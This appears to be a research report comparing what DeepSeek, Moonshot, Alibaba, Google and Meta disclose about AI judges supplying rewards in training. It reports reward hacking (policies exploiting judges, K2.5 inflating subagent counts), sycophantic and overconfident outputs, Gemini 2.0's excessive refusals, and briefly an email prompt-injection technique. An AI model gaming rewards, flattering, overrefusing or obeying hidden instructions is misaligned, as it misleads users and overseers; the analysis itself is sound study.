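DeepSeek-GRM is a research project, so it is at most indirect evidence of how the company trained its released models. But it shows that by spring 2025 DeepSeek was working on the problem it had named in the R1 paper, where it hoped for "a robust reward model" for tasks such as writing.

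### Judges for proofs and for general tasks

By November 2025 DeepSeek was using an AI judge for mathematical proofs, which it had excluded from R1. A rule that checks final answers doesn't work for proofs, which often have no final answer, and it also rewards a model for reaching the right number by bad reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that both writes proofs and grades them.

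DeepSeek first trained a verifier, a language model that looks for faults in a proof and judges its quality. A verifier can reach the right verdict while reporting errors that aren't there, so DeepSeek added a check on whether the faults are real, called meta-verification. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for high-quality proofs and for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. As that model improved, its proofs became harder to grade, so DeepSeek used more computing power for each verification. It used the results to label the difficult proofs without human annotation and train a better verifier.

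AI feedback thus trains the judge as well as the policy. The paper is specific on claims A, B and C, since proof-writing is a capability, and it largely supports claim D because one model serves as both judge and policy. The method's obvious weakness is that meta-verification catches faults the verifier has invented but offers less protection against faults it has missed. If the writer learns to leave a kind of gap that the verifier overlooks, automatic labelling could train the next verifier to overlook it too.

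DeepSeek also moved toward written criteria for its general-purpose models. For V3 and R1, it had asked its judges for an overall preference. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on the company's December 2025 release, describes a generative reward model for general tasks that uses a separate rubric for each prompt. This statement is specific on claims A and B, and it concerns a product.

In the same report, DeepSeek writes that a "length constraint reward model" held back V3.2's benchmark results, which improved without it. The phrase alone is not evidence of an AI judge, because measuring length takes no judgement about quality. This is another term that could mislead someone searching by keyword.

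### V4: the policy as its own judge

DeepSeek's next flagship, V4, comes in two sizes, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it assembled training prompts with rubrics and replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model that scores the policy's rollouts.

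That reward model is the policy itself, so the same weights write the answers and grade them, and reinforcement learning improves both skills together. DeepSeek argues that the model uses its reasoning ability when it grades, so its scores are "highly robust" and it needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. Training a model to judge requires some way to tell good verdicts from bad ones. The human annotations may serve that purpose, but DeepSeek doesn't explain how it rewarded the judging.

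The design addresses one objection in the R1 paper, because there is no longer a separate reward model to retrain. It does less to prevent exploitation, since a policy that comes to favour confident, polished answers may both write more of them and give them higher marks. Shan and Shao warn about this feedback loop. For R1, DeepSeek published a curve showing reward rising as programming ability fell. Its account of V4's reward model includes no comparable measurement to support the word "robust".

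There is a further complication, which affects what it means to say that V4 learned from an AI judge. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialists, each in a domain such as mathematics or programming. It then merged more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to predict each next token as a teacher would. The student minimises this quantity:

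L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

Here π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is the i-th teacher and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives that teacher. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are identical. The formula contains no reward, and no judge scores anything in this stage.

The judge influences the released model through its teachers, which are specialist models. If a specialist was trained to write reports using rubric scores as the reward, the student copies habits that those scores produced. A regulator who inspected only the last stage of V4's training would find more than ten teachers and no sign of a judge. On a narrow reading of claim B, the final model never received a reward from a judge. An assessor should reject that reading, because it would let any developer avoid a rule on AI feedback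 by training a specialist with a judge and then copying the specialist.

Distillation also makes claim D's question about share harder to answer. Answering it requires the weight of each teacher and the proportion of each teacher's reward that came from the judge. DeepSeek discloses neither, saying only that a teacher's weight usually depends on its relative importance.

Readers who rely on summaries will learn even less. NVIDIA's model card for the larger version, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, lists the collection and labelling of training data as "Undisclosed". Its outline of post-training mentions the specialists, GRPO and distillation, but not the source of the reward. An assessor working from that outline would conclude that DeepSeek had disclosed nothing about AI judges for V4, although DeepSeek's own report is quite specific about them.

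### The remaining gaps

The table applies the five-grade scale to the three general-purpose models whose rewards DeepSeek describes in most detail.

| Claim | V3 | R1 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: some AI judgement entered training | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| B: a judge's score served as reward or label | Specific: votes gave feedback on open-ended questions | Specific: labels on 66,000 pairs | Specific: rubric scores on specialists' rollouts |
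| C: the reward trained capability | General: DeepSeek describes the effect as alignment | Specific: helpfulness had its own reward model | General: the reward covered "hard-to-verify tasks" |
| D, identity: the judge was the model or a predecessor | Specific: V3 itself | Specific: V3, which shares R1's pre-trained base | Specific: the policy itself |
| D, share: the judge supplied a substantial share | Silence | A ceiling only: the last 400 of 1,700 steps | Silence |

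R1's entry for identity needs a qualification. V3 is closer to a sibling of R1 than a predecessor, because DeepSeek trained both from V3-Base. V3's fine-tuning data also included answers from an internal version of R1.

The prompts are the best-documented part of R1's judging. Anyone can use the two that DeepSeek published to run V3 on a pair of answers and see roughly what the judge would have decided. Outsiders can't do this for V4, because DeepSeek's description of its post-training includes neither the judge's prompt nor an example of a rubric. The description also doesn't identify who wrote the rubrics. If a model wrote them, AI judgement entered the reward that way too. DeepSeek released V4's weights and code under the MIT licence, so outsiders can ask the model to grade answers, but they can't reproduce the rewards that trained it without the rubrics.

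Nearly every report omits the share of reward that came from judges, the figure that a rule like ControlAI's would depend on most. DeepSeek may well have the records to calculate it. In the V4 report, DeepSeek describes one log that saves each token as a model generates it, so that an interrupted rollout can resume, and another that records every command an agent runs in its test environment, so that engineers can trace or replay what the agent did. DeepSeek doesn't say how long it keeps these logs or whether they include the judge's verdicts.

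DeepSeek has published its judges' accuracy on benchmarks, but not on the answers they marked in training. V3's score of 87.0 on RewardBench means it picked the worse answer in roughly one pair in eight. Its error rate on R1's preference pairs may have been lower, because DeepSeek averaged four judgements and dropped the close calls, or higher, if R1's prompts were harder than the benchmark's. DeepSeek's account of the labelling includes no comparison with human choices. An error rate of 5% would have put about 3,300 wrong labels into the helpfulness reward model's training data, and R1 could have exploited any consistent bias in those errors.

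## What Qwen's and Moonshot's reports disclose

Moonshot and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, have both published reports on training runs that used a language model's verdicts as rewards. In July 2025, nine months before DeepSeek's V4 report, Moonshot described a flagship model, Kimi K2, that judged its own answers. K2 is therefore a good test of claim D, which concerns who the judge was and how much of the reward came from its verdicts. Moonshot states that K2 was the judge but gives no figure for its share of the reward.

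### Kimi k1.5 and the marking of maths answers

Moonshot introduced an earlier reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in January 2025, the same month as DeepSeek-R1. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), each answer in reinforcement learning received a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not. Test cases determined whether code was correct. Maths answers were harder to check because a correct answer can take several forms. If the answer key has a² − 4 and the model writes (a + 2)(a − 2), a program that compares the two strings will mark the answer wrong.

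Moonshot trained two reward models to deal with this. Both took the question, the reference answer and the policy's response as input. One, the "Classic RM", was a scalar reward model in the style of InstructGPT's, trained on about 800,000 examples. The other, a generative reward model, was a Kimi model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples that included written reasoning, and it reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. In Moonshot's manual spot checks, the scalar model was right about 84.4% of the time and the generative model about 98.5%. Moonshot used the generative model in training.

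At those rates, the scalar model would give about 156 wrong rewards in every 1,000 answers and the reasoning model 15. Some of the gain may come from richer training data, since an example with written reasoning contains more to learn from than one without. Moonshot doesn't report how many answers it checked, or whether the remaining errors were mostly wrong answers accepted or right answers rejected. Accepting wrong answers is the more dangerous error, because the policy can learn to produce more of them.

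The judge's verdict also affected a part of the reward that looks like pure arithmetic. To stop answers from growing ever longer, Moonshot added a length reward, which software computed for each group of answers to the same question:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

A correct answer gets λ, and an incorrect one gets the lower of λ and zero. The shortest answer in a group therefore earns +0.5 if it is correct and nothing if it is not. When the judge wrongly rejects that answer, the policy loses both the point for correctness and the length bonus. Moonshot multiplied the length reward by an undisclosed weight and did not apply the length reward early in training. An assessor who counted the length reward as a fixed check would understate how much of the reward depended on the judge.

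Two phrases in the report could mislead someone searching by keyword. The abstract lists "process reward models" among the techniques that k1.5 did without. Process reward models score the intermediate steps of a solution, so this doesn't rule out a judge that grades final answers. In programming contests, a "special judge" is a program that checks answers to problems with more than one acceptable output. Moonshot had k1.5 write test cases for contest problems that didn't need one, so the model helped build a check, as with DeepSeek's V2.5, but didn't judge answers itself. Moonshot kept the tests on which known correct solutions agreed, which yielded 323 usable problems from a sample of 1,000.

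The report is specific on claims A, B and C. It identifies the judge only as "the Kimi model", which could be k1.5 or something older. It doesn't give the proportion of training questions that went to the judge.

### How Kimi K2 judged its own answers

Moonshot developed what it calls the Self-Critique Rubric Reward for creative writing and open-ended questions, which have no answer key like the one the maths judge used. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes a process in which K2 is both the actor that writes answers and the critic that judges them.

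1. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tunes K2 on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, so that it starts out as a competent judge.
2. The actor writes several answers to a general prompt.
3. The critic compares the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics, and these comparisons produce a ranking.
4. The ranking supplies the reward for updating the actor.
5. Meanwhile, the actor's attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards are used to keep updating the critic.

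The rubrics come in three kinds. Moonshot prints three core rubrics, which call for clear and relevant answers, fluent and engaging conversation, and an objective tone without flattery or remarks about the question itself. It also prints two prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening with a compliment such as "Good question!", and the other forbids sentences that explain why the answer is a good one. A judge could easily give higher scores to answers that do either, so training would tend to reinforce both habits. Moonshot's data team wrote the remaining rubrics for particular kinds of instruction, and the report includes no examples of these.

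Some rubrics can be mandatory, but K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors". In the street-lamp example, software turned passes and fails into a score by a fixed formula, so anyone with the verdicts could recompute the reward. Because K2's critic can vary how much each rubric counts, an inspector who had every rubric would still need the critic's parameters from that point in training to reproduce its choice.

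### From a ranking to a reward

Moonshot publishes the formula that uses the reward. For each answer, training minimises the square of

r − r̄ − τ · log(π_θ ÷ π_old)

where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the mean reward of the answers to the same prompt, and π_θ and π_old are the probabilities that the new and old versions of the policy assign to the answer. The square is smallest when the new probability equals the old one multiplied by e^((r − r̄)/τ). Answers with above-average rewards become more probable, and a larger τ makes the change smaller. Unlike GRPO, the formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

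The formula needs a number for r, and Moonshot doesn't explain how it got one from the critic's ranking. One simple way would be to use the share of comparisons that an answer wins. Suppose there are four answers, and each is compared with the other three. If the best answer wins three comparisons, the second wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so the best answer gets an advantage of +0.5.

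Under that method, four bad poems would get the same rewards as four good ones, because a ranking always has a top and a bottom. Ranking avoids the ties that pass-or-fail grading often produces, but Moonshot would need some other test to tell whether the poems were getting better during training.

Pairwise comparison can also require a lot of compute. DeepSeek used 16 answers per prompt for R1-Zero, and comparing every pair of 16 answers would take 120 judgements. Moonshot doesn't say how many answers it used per prompt or whether the critic compared every pair. These judgements would use a large share of the compute, which may help an inspector who has access to the logs.

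### How maths keeps the critic up to date

A fixed critic becomes less useful as the policy changes and produces answers unlike those the critic was trained on. DeepSeek avoided neural rewards in R1-Zero partly because retraining the reward model takes additional resources. Moonshot instead made retraining the critic part of its training process.

Moonshot's report gives neither the critic's training objective nor the form of its training examples, but a simple case shows how the training might work. If the actor solves an equation eight times and the answer key shows that three of the solutions are right, the critic can learn to prefer those three to the other five. Moonshot expects the skill to carry over, so that a critic that gets better at spotting errors in maths will also get better at judging an essay's argument. It describes this as grounding subjective judgements in verifiable data.

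The argument is plausible for essays that depend on reasoning but weaker for matters of taste, because no answer key can correct a critic that scores the wrong kind of poem highly. To test the method, Moonshot could have trained one version of K2 with a critic that kept learning and another with a fixed critic, then asked people to compare the two versions' writing. Its account of the method contains no such experiment.

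There is a further problem with the word "verifiable". Moonshot calls its collection of checkable tasks the "Verifiable Rewards Gym", but several of the checks in it are language models:

- For complex instructions, code checks requirements such as length, while a language model judges requirements that need interpretation. Another layer looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed the instruction.
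- For faithfulness, Moonshot trained a judge to find sentences that make a factual claim without support in the material supplied. The judge serves as a reward model.
- For safety, one model writes prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer, the target model responds, and a judge marks whether the attack succeeded.

An assessor who took "verifiable" literally would miss all of these judges. The instruction and faithfulness judges were used to train capability, or something close to it, while the safety judge served a different purpose. Moonshot also writes that it updated K2's critic with answers to "verifiable-reward prompts". If these prompts included the complex instructions, some of what the critic learned came from another AI judge's verdicts rather than an answer key.

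### The bias that Moonshot reports

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even on questions where the right answer is uncertain. It attributes this to rules that penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and to core rubrics that reward a single clear recommendation when the user asks for one. It concludes that K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty.

This disclosure is unusually candid, and it suggests that the printed list of rubrics is incomplete. Moonshot attributes the ban on hedging to its prescriptive rules, but the two it prints concern praise and self-justification, and neither would stop a model from writing "this may not be accurate". Either there were more prescriptive rules or the critic applied the printed ones very broadly.

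It is hard to tell how much the self-critique reward improved K2. K2 had a win rate of 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (72.8%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (68.5%). As with R1, part of that result may reflect a fit to the benchmark's AI judge. K2's ranking by human users offers some reassurance. On July 17, 2025, it was fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, where users vote between anonymous answers, with more than 3,000 votes. But those votes rate the whole model, so they don't show how much the self-critique reward contributed.

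The faithfulness score needs similar care, because Moonshot modelled its faithfulness judge on the framework of the benchmark, FACTS Grounding. K2 scored 88.5, well above DeepSeek-V3's 68.3. The benchmark uses judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the model that judged K2 in training didn't grade it, but K2 had been trained on a very similar task.

### K2's other rubrics

K2's report describes another judge that is easy to confuse with the critic because both mark work against rubrics. This one filtered training data for tool use before reinforcement learning.

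Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had language models invent over 20,000 more. It created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and gave each agent tasks with a rubric for success. Language models played the users, and a simulator produced the tools' results. A judge then marked each attempt against its rubric, and Moonshot kept only those that met the criteria. For coding tasks, Moonshot also ran real software and tests.

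Moonshot trained K2 to imitate the attempts that passed the judge, a process it compares to large-scale rejection sampling. Because this judge only filtered attempts, this part of the report supports claim A but nothing stronger.

### What K2's report supports on claim D

Moonshot writes that "the model evaluates its own outputs" and calls the two roles the K2 actor and the K2 critic. This leaves open whether one set of weights did both jobs, as in DeepSeek's V4, or whether Moonshot trained a separate copy of K2 as the critic. The reference to refining "the critic model" suggests a copy, while the description of the model evaluating itself suggests a single set of weights. Either arrangement fits Moonshot's claim that K2 was its own judge, because a copy of K2 is still K2 or its immediate predecessor.

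Moonshot doesn't report how many general prompts K2 trained on, how many verifiable ones, or how it weighted the two, so the self-critique reward could have been 5% of the total or 50%. The report's introduction presents it as one of two parts of the training framework, which suggests that it was more than a minor addition. But the verifiable tasks covered maths, science, logic, competitive programming and software engineering, and may have made up most of the training.

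K2's report doesn't give enough information to apply a rule like ControlAI's, which depends on whether an AI had a major role. But it would justify asking Moonshot for the number of prompts of each type and the rewards they produced. Moonshot could provide these from ordinary training logs, if it kept them.

### K2.5: judges on top of tests

Moonshot extended the method in its next report, *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026), which covers a version of K2 that also handles images and video. Moonshot used rules to reward tasks with checkable outcomes and generative reward models for general tasks. It applied the generative models beyond conversation, to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents and other artefacts.

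Many of the visual tasks had fixed checks. When K2.5 had to outline an object in a picture, software measured how far its outline overlapped with the correct one, and when it had to read text, software counted the wrong characters. For complex visual puzzles that Moonshot created, Kimi K2 provided the feedback. Moonshot thus specifically states that a predecessor judged its successor's answers, though only for this kind of task. Moonshot writes that the other generative reward models extend K2's self-critique method but doesn't name the model behind them. An assessor should record that Moonshot implies they were Kimi models.

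These reward models worked "on top of verified reward signals". A coding agent might be rewarded because its program passes the tests, and rewarded further because a judge finds the result helpful, well presented and close to what the user asked for. Moonshot doesn't give the formula for combining the two rewards. If they are added, the judge's effective share can grow during training while its nominal weight stays the same, because the tests stop separating the policy's attempts at a task once all of them pass. A single percentage for the whole training run would not show this change.

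To prevent reward hacking, Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different contexts, so that the policy couldn't learn to satisfy just one. These rubrics are harder to examine than K2's because Moonshot's account of the reward doesn't include their wording. Moonshot lists qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and "aesthetic quality", and refers to "Kimi's internal value criteria".

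K2.5 also introduced Agent Swarm, in which one model, the orchestrator, splits a task among several subagents that work at the same time. Moonshot gives the orchestrator's reward as

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the policy for creating subagents, the second for subtasks that the subagents complete, and the third for the result. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training because the policy could otherwise collect points by creating unnecessary subagents. By the end, the only remaining term was r_perf, which evaluates the "overall success and quality" of the solution. A fixed check may measure success and an AI judge may measure quality, but readers can't tell from the formula whether this is so, or how much of the reward came from AI feedback.

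The subagents were frozen earlier versions of the policy. They did the work but didn't grade it, so their use isn't evidence for claim D.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) uses Agent Swarm as its main worked example and calls it the clearest published example of its kind, but finds that the public material has too little detail on the optimiser, data and experiments for outsiders to reproduce the training. The paper describes r_parallel as a reward for real gains in speed, whereas Moonshot describes it as a reward for creating subagents. An assessor should therefore work from the developer's own text where there is one.

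### Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

Alibaba's Qwen team disclosed less about judges for Qwen2.5, its 2024 model family. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes filtering fine-tuning data with a "critic model" and a multi-agent scoring system, and keeping only the answers that passed every check. This description is specific on claim A. In reinforcement learning, the reward came from a reward model trained on pairs of answers labeled for qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and concision. Some labels came from people and others from "automated" methods.

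"Automated" could mean that a language model chose the better answer, or that software ran the code in both answers and checked which worked. Qwen used such software checks elsewhere in the same pipeline. The report is therefore at most general on claim B, and if a model did judge the answers, the report doesn't identify it.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, from May 2025, is much clearer. Qwen trained its two flagship Qwen3 models in four stages: fine-tuning on long examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning on maths and code, further fine-tuning so that the model could answer with or without visible reasoning, and general reinforcement learning. The last stage covered more than 20 tasks, including following instructions, using tools and answering from retrieved documents, and used three types of reward.

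| Type of reward | What produced the score | Reference answer | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Fixed checks, for example on format | Depends on the task | Verifiable reward |
| Model-based, with a reference | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to score the response | Yes | Model-graded reward |
| Model-based, without a reference | A reward model trained on human preferences | No | Scalar reward model |

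Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is an openly available 72-billion-parameter model from the previous Qwen generation. The Qwen team said it used the model because fixed rules reject correct answers in an unexpected form, the same reason Moonshot had given for k1.5. Moonshot had trained a judge for the job, while Qwen prompted an existing model, which takes fewer resources. But the Qwen team's description of the reward doesn't report spot checks like Moonshot's, so outsiders don't know how often the judge was wrong.

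Qwen3's reward without a reference answer came from a scalar reward model trained on human preferences, but readers can easily mistake it for an AI judge because it is called "model-based". R1's scalar reward model, by contrast, learned from V3's verdicts.

For claim D, Qwen3's report names the exact judge, which is a predecessor of Qwen3 but not an earlier version of the same weights, since Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3 from scratch. The report doesn't state how many of the 20-odd tasks in the general stage used the judge or how much weight its scores had. That stage, the last one, came after a separate stage of reinforcement learning on maths and code with fixed checks, so the judge could have supplied a large share of the reward in the last stage but only a small share of the total.

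The Qwen team measured the effect of the general stage on one of the flagships. Instruction following and tool use improved, while results on competition maths and programming fell slightly over the last two stages. The measurement covers all three types of reward together, so it cannot isolate the judge's contribution.

The smaller Qwen3 models learned mainly by distillation from the larger ones, so the judge influenced them only through their teachers, as with V4. Here the teachers and students are separate products, so a rule that covered only the model being inspected would identify the judge's role in training the flagship but miss its indirect influence on the smaller models.

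### The grades side by side

| Claim | Kimi k1.5 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: some AI judgement entered training | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| B: a judge's score served as reward or label | Specific: verdicts on maths answers | Specific: pairwise rankings | Specific: scores for general tasks and agents | General: "automated" labels | Specific: scores against a reference |
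| C: the reward trained capability | Specific | Specific, though mixed with safety | Specific | General | Specific |
| D, identity: the judge was the model or a predecessor | General: a Kimi model | Specific: K2 itself | Specific for visual puzzles, implication elsewhere | Silence | Specific: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
| D, share: the judge supplied a substantial share | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence |

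K2's entry under claim C needs explanation because the critic combines several aims in one ranking. Moonshot lists the aims of the self-critique reward as helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning, factuality and safety. Most of these are capabilities, and Moonshot credits the method with improvements in creative writing and complex reasoning. But no one outside the company can separate the reward's effect on K2's capabilities from its effect on how careful the model is.

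### The flagships of 2026

Both companies have released models since these reports, with varying amounts of documentation. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights in April 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a research paper from July, cites a technical report for Kimi K2 but only a product page for K2.6. It also cites a technical report for Qwen3 but a blog post for Qwen3.5, which came out in February.

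A citation is weak evidence that no fuller report exists, because researchers often cite whatever they find first. If there was none, an assessor could reasonably guess that K2.6 had the same rewards as K2.5. That guess should count only as an implication, because Moonshot changed its use of judges considerably between K2 and K2.5, which were only seven months apart.

Moonshot returned to a full report with Kimi K3. In its launch post, Kimi (2026) promised the weights by July 27 and left the details of training to a technical report. That report, *Kimi K3* (2026), appeared on July 27 and describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its abstract mentions reinforcement learning in "general, agentic, and coding domains" but not the source of the rewards. K2 and K2.5 relied on judges most for general tasks, so the abstract alone implies claims A and B, but it does not disclose the judge's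 identity or share.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a summary by codepointer, covers three parts of the 47-page K3 report: the attention design, the code that makes it fast, and reinforcement learning for agents in 51 million sandboxes, which are small isolated virtual machines. Either a test suite or a language model can grade what an agent produces in a sandbox, and Moonshot had already used a language model to grade K2.5's coding agents. Someone who read only the summary might miss this and assume that software checks supplied all of K3's rewards.

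Alibaba has moved some way toward releasing less and disclosing less. It kept the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of September 2025, private and introduced the model in a blog post. But open weights don't always come with more disclosure. Moonshot released the weights of both K2.6 and K3, and published a long report on K3 but apparently little about how it trained K2.6. As with V4, open weights alone don't reveal the rewards, so a regulator that relied on developers to release their weights would still have to require a report on how they trained the model.

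## What Google and Meta disclose

Google and Meta have each published a long technical report that shows how AI judges shaped a model's training, then much shorter documents about later models. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google says it used generative rewards in reinforcement learning, which supports claim B. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 supports only claim A, because it describes language models that filtered training data, while people made the choices used to train the reward model.

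### Gemini 2.5 and generative rewards

The first Gemini models, from December 2023, learned from human feedback "using a reward model", according to a section of Google's report that HackerNoon reposted. Google's later report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), mentions human preference data in the post-training of both Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5. According to that report, Google had put more computing power into reinforcement learning since Gemini 1.5, with "a focus on verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards", which it describes as more sophisticated and scalable feedback.

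That sentence is the clearest public evidence that Google trained a Gemini model on an AI judge's scores. It appeared in the first edition of *Gemini 2.5*, dated 17 June 2025. In a later edition, Google raised the score it reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 69.0% to 74.2% but did not change the sentence on rewards.

Google doesn't define "model-based generative rewards". "Model-based" alone is ambiguous, since Qwen used it for both a scalar reward model and a judge, but with "generative" added, the phrase most naturally means a generative reward model. The sentence also doesn't show that Gemini 1.5 had no such rewards, because a new "focus" on them could mean that Google used them more than before.

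Google writes that the changes let Gemini 2.5 learn from more complex tasks, including ones with several steps and tools, and contributed to better performance across the board. One of its examples is Gemini 2.5 Pro's 122-point gain over Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena's user-voted leaderboard. But Google credits that gain to better data, more computing and better algorithms together. It doesn't name a task on which a generative reward scored the answers, so it addresses Claim C only in general terms.

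Google only hints at which model acts as the judge. It made a point of "leveraging the model itself" to improve data quality in fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Gemini evidently checked some of the data, but Google does not say that Gemini scored its own rollouts, whereas Moonshot did say this about K2.

The report doesn't include how many answers a generative reward scored, though it gives precise figures for other parts of training. For example, Google repeated about 0.25% of training steps because it suspected corrupted data, and 6% of those cases turned out to be real hardware faults. Google also trained its smaller models, Flash size and below, by distillation. It doesn't identify the teacher models or explain whether they had already been through reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether a judge also influenced the smaller models through distillation.

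### The critic in Gemini's safety training

The safety chapter of *Gemini 2.5* describes a judge in much more detail. Google calls the method reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. The reward comes from both the Data Reward Model, which Google trained on people's comparisons of answers, and the Critic, "a prompted model that grades responses according to pre-defined rubrics".

Google says it can change what the Critic rewards by editing the rubric, whereas changing what the Data Reward Model rewards requires collecting new comparisons from people and training again. Google can also test the new rubric outside the training run.

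This is a specific statement for claim B but weak evidence for claim C. Google used the method to steer Gemini away from policy violations and make it helpful, which in this chapter mostly means not refusing without good reason. The Gemini 2.0 models had refused too many harmless requests. On Google's automated measure of helpfulness and instruction following, Gemini 2.0 Flash did 13.2% worse than Gemini 1.5 Flash, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.8% better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model that stops refusing a question may have been able to answer it all along, so the improvement needn't reflect any new capability. Google also doesn't separate the Critic's contribution from that of the human comparisons.

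The two passages together suggest that Google's capability rewards also came from prompted models with rubrics. That wouldn't surprise me, but it is an inference, so an assessor should grade it as an implication.

In Google's automated red teaming, Gemini models write attacks meant to provoke bad answers, and other Gemini models judge whether the attacks worked. Google writes that the attackers use these scores as a "reward signal". They use the reward to improve their attacks, and it does not go to the Gemini model under test. Google did build training sets from what the attacks uncovered, so these judges are also evidence for claim A. The "Actor Critic" in the same chapter is a technique for hiding malicious instructions in an email and is unrelated to the Critic.

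### Shorter documents for Gemini 3 and later models

Google DeepMind's eight-page *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has far less on training than the Gemini 2.5 report, though Google promises more essential information than in earlier model cards, which may be true. The card lists "reinforcement learning data" and "human-preference data" among the post-training data, and says the reinforcement learning could draw on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. It doesn't name the source of any reward. The mention of theorem proving doesn't show whether an AI judge was used, because software can check proofs written in a formal language, but a language model can also grade proofs, as one did at DeepSeek.

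The Critic reappears in the card's list of safety measures, which includes "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". Readers who know the Gemini 2.5 report will recognise the method, but those who have only the card can't tell whether a critic is a language model or a person. The card alone therefore makes at most a general statement on claims A and B. It has no information on whether a judge was used to train capabilities.

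The card also states that Gemini 3 Pro is not "a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". This has no bearing on claim D. A judge supplies only scores, so Google could have trained Gemini 3 Pro from scratch and still used an older Gemini to grade its answers.

Google DeepMind's later model cards mostly refer readers to other cards for training data. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* both refer to the Gemini 3 Pro card, though the Flash card's referral names the wrong model, Gemini 3 Pro Image, presumably because someone copied the text from another card. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card. If a developer put an existing model through another round of reinforcement learning with a new judge, a referral to the older model's card wouldn't reveal it. In its EU training summary for Gemini, Google (2026) describes post-training data in nearly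 the same sentence as in the Gemini 3 Pro card.

Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews". It dates the cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between May and September 2026, and the one for Gemini 4 Argon to October. A new generation is a natural occasion for Google to explain its training rewards again. To match the 2025 report, the Argon card would have to name the source of the reward in capability training, since another mention of critic feedback among the safety measures would add no new information.

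According to the newsletter Interconnects, the first report on Google's open-weight Gemma models was light on technical detail but confirmed that Google used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, to learn from human feedback. By contrast, the Gemini 2.5 report mentions only "algorithmic changes". Google DeepMind's download page for Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model, links to a technical report, so Google has continued to publish such reports for its open-weight models. These reports are only indirect evidence about Gemini, since Google could train a small open model on human preferences and its flagship on an AI judge's scores.

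### Llama 3: human preferences and a Llama filter

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives enough detail to distinguish the reward model from the judges. Annotators compared two answers, usually from different versions of the model, and rated how strongly they preferred one on a four-level scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". They could also edit the preferred answer or tell the model how to improve it. Meta discarded pairs in which the answers were too similar and trained a reward model on the rest. About 82% of the comparisons concerned general English and about 7% code.

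Meta then ran six rounds of post-training. In each round, it used rejection sampling, in which the reward model picked the best of 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and fine-tuned the language model on the chosen answers along with other data. Each round ended with direct preference optimization on the human comparisons. Meta had tried PPO but found that it needed more compute and performed worse, especially at following instructions. The main pipeline therefore had no stage that gave the policy a score for each rollout, from a judge or any other source.

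Language models did judge a great deal of the fine-tuning data, most of which models had also written:

- **General quality.** Llama 3 marked examples of general English out of three, for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and examples of code out of two. Meta kept an example if Llama gave it full marks or the reward model placed it in the top quarter.
- **Code.** Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each answer 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for style, and Meta kept only those that scored 2.
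- **Explanations of code.** Llama 3 wrote documentation for a piece of code, then tried to recreate the code from the documentation. It compared the result with the original, and Meta kept the examples with the highest scores.
- **Mathematics.** Llama 3 checked whether step-by-step solutions were valid. Separate reward models removed solutions with faulty steps.
- **Facts.** Llama 3 answered questions about passages from its pre-training data and judged its answers against the passages. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, it wrote a refusal for the model to learn from.

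The first filter lets the judge, Llama, add examples but not remove any that the reward model rated highly. Meta found that their ratings often differed. If Llama gave full marks to a quarter of the examples, independently of the reward model, Meta would keep about 44% of the data instead of the 25% selected by the reward model alone.

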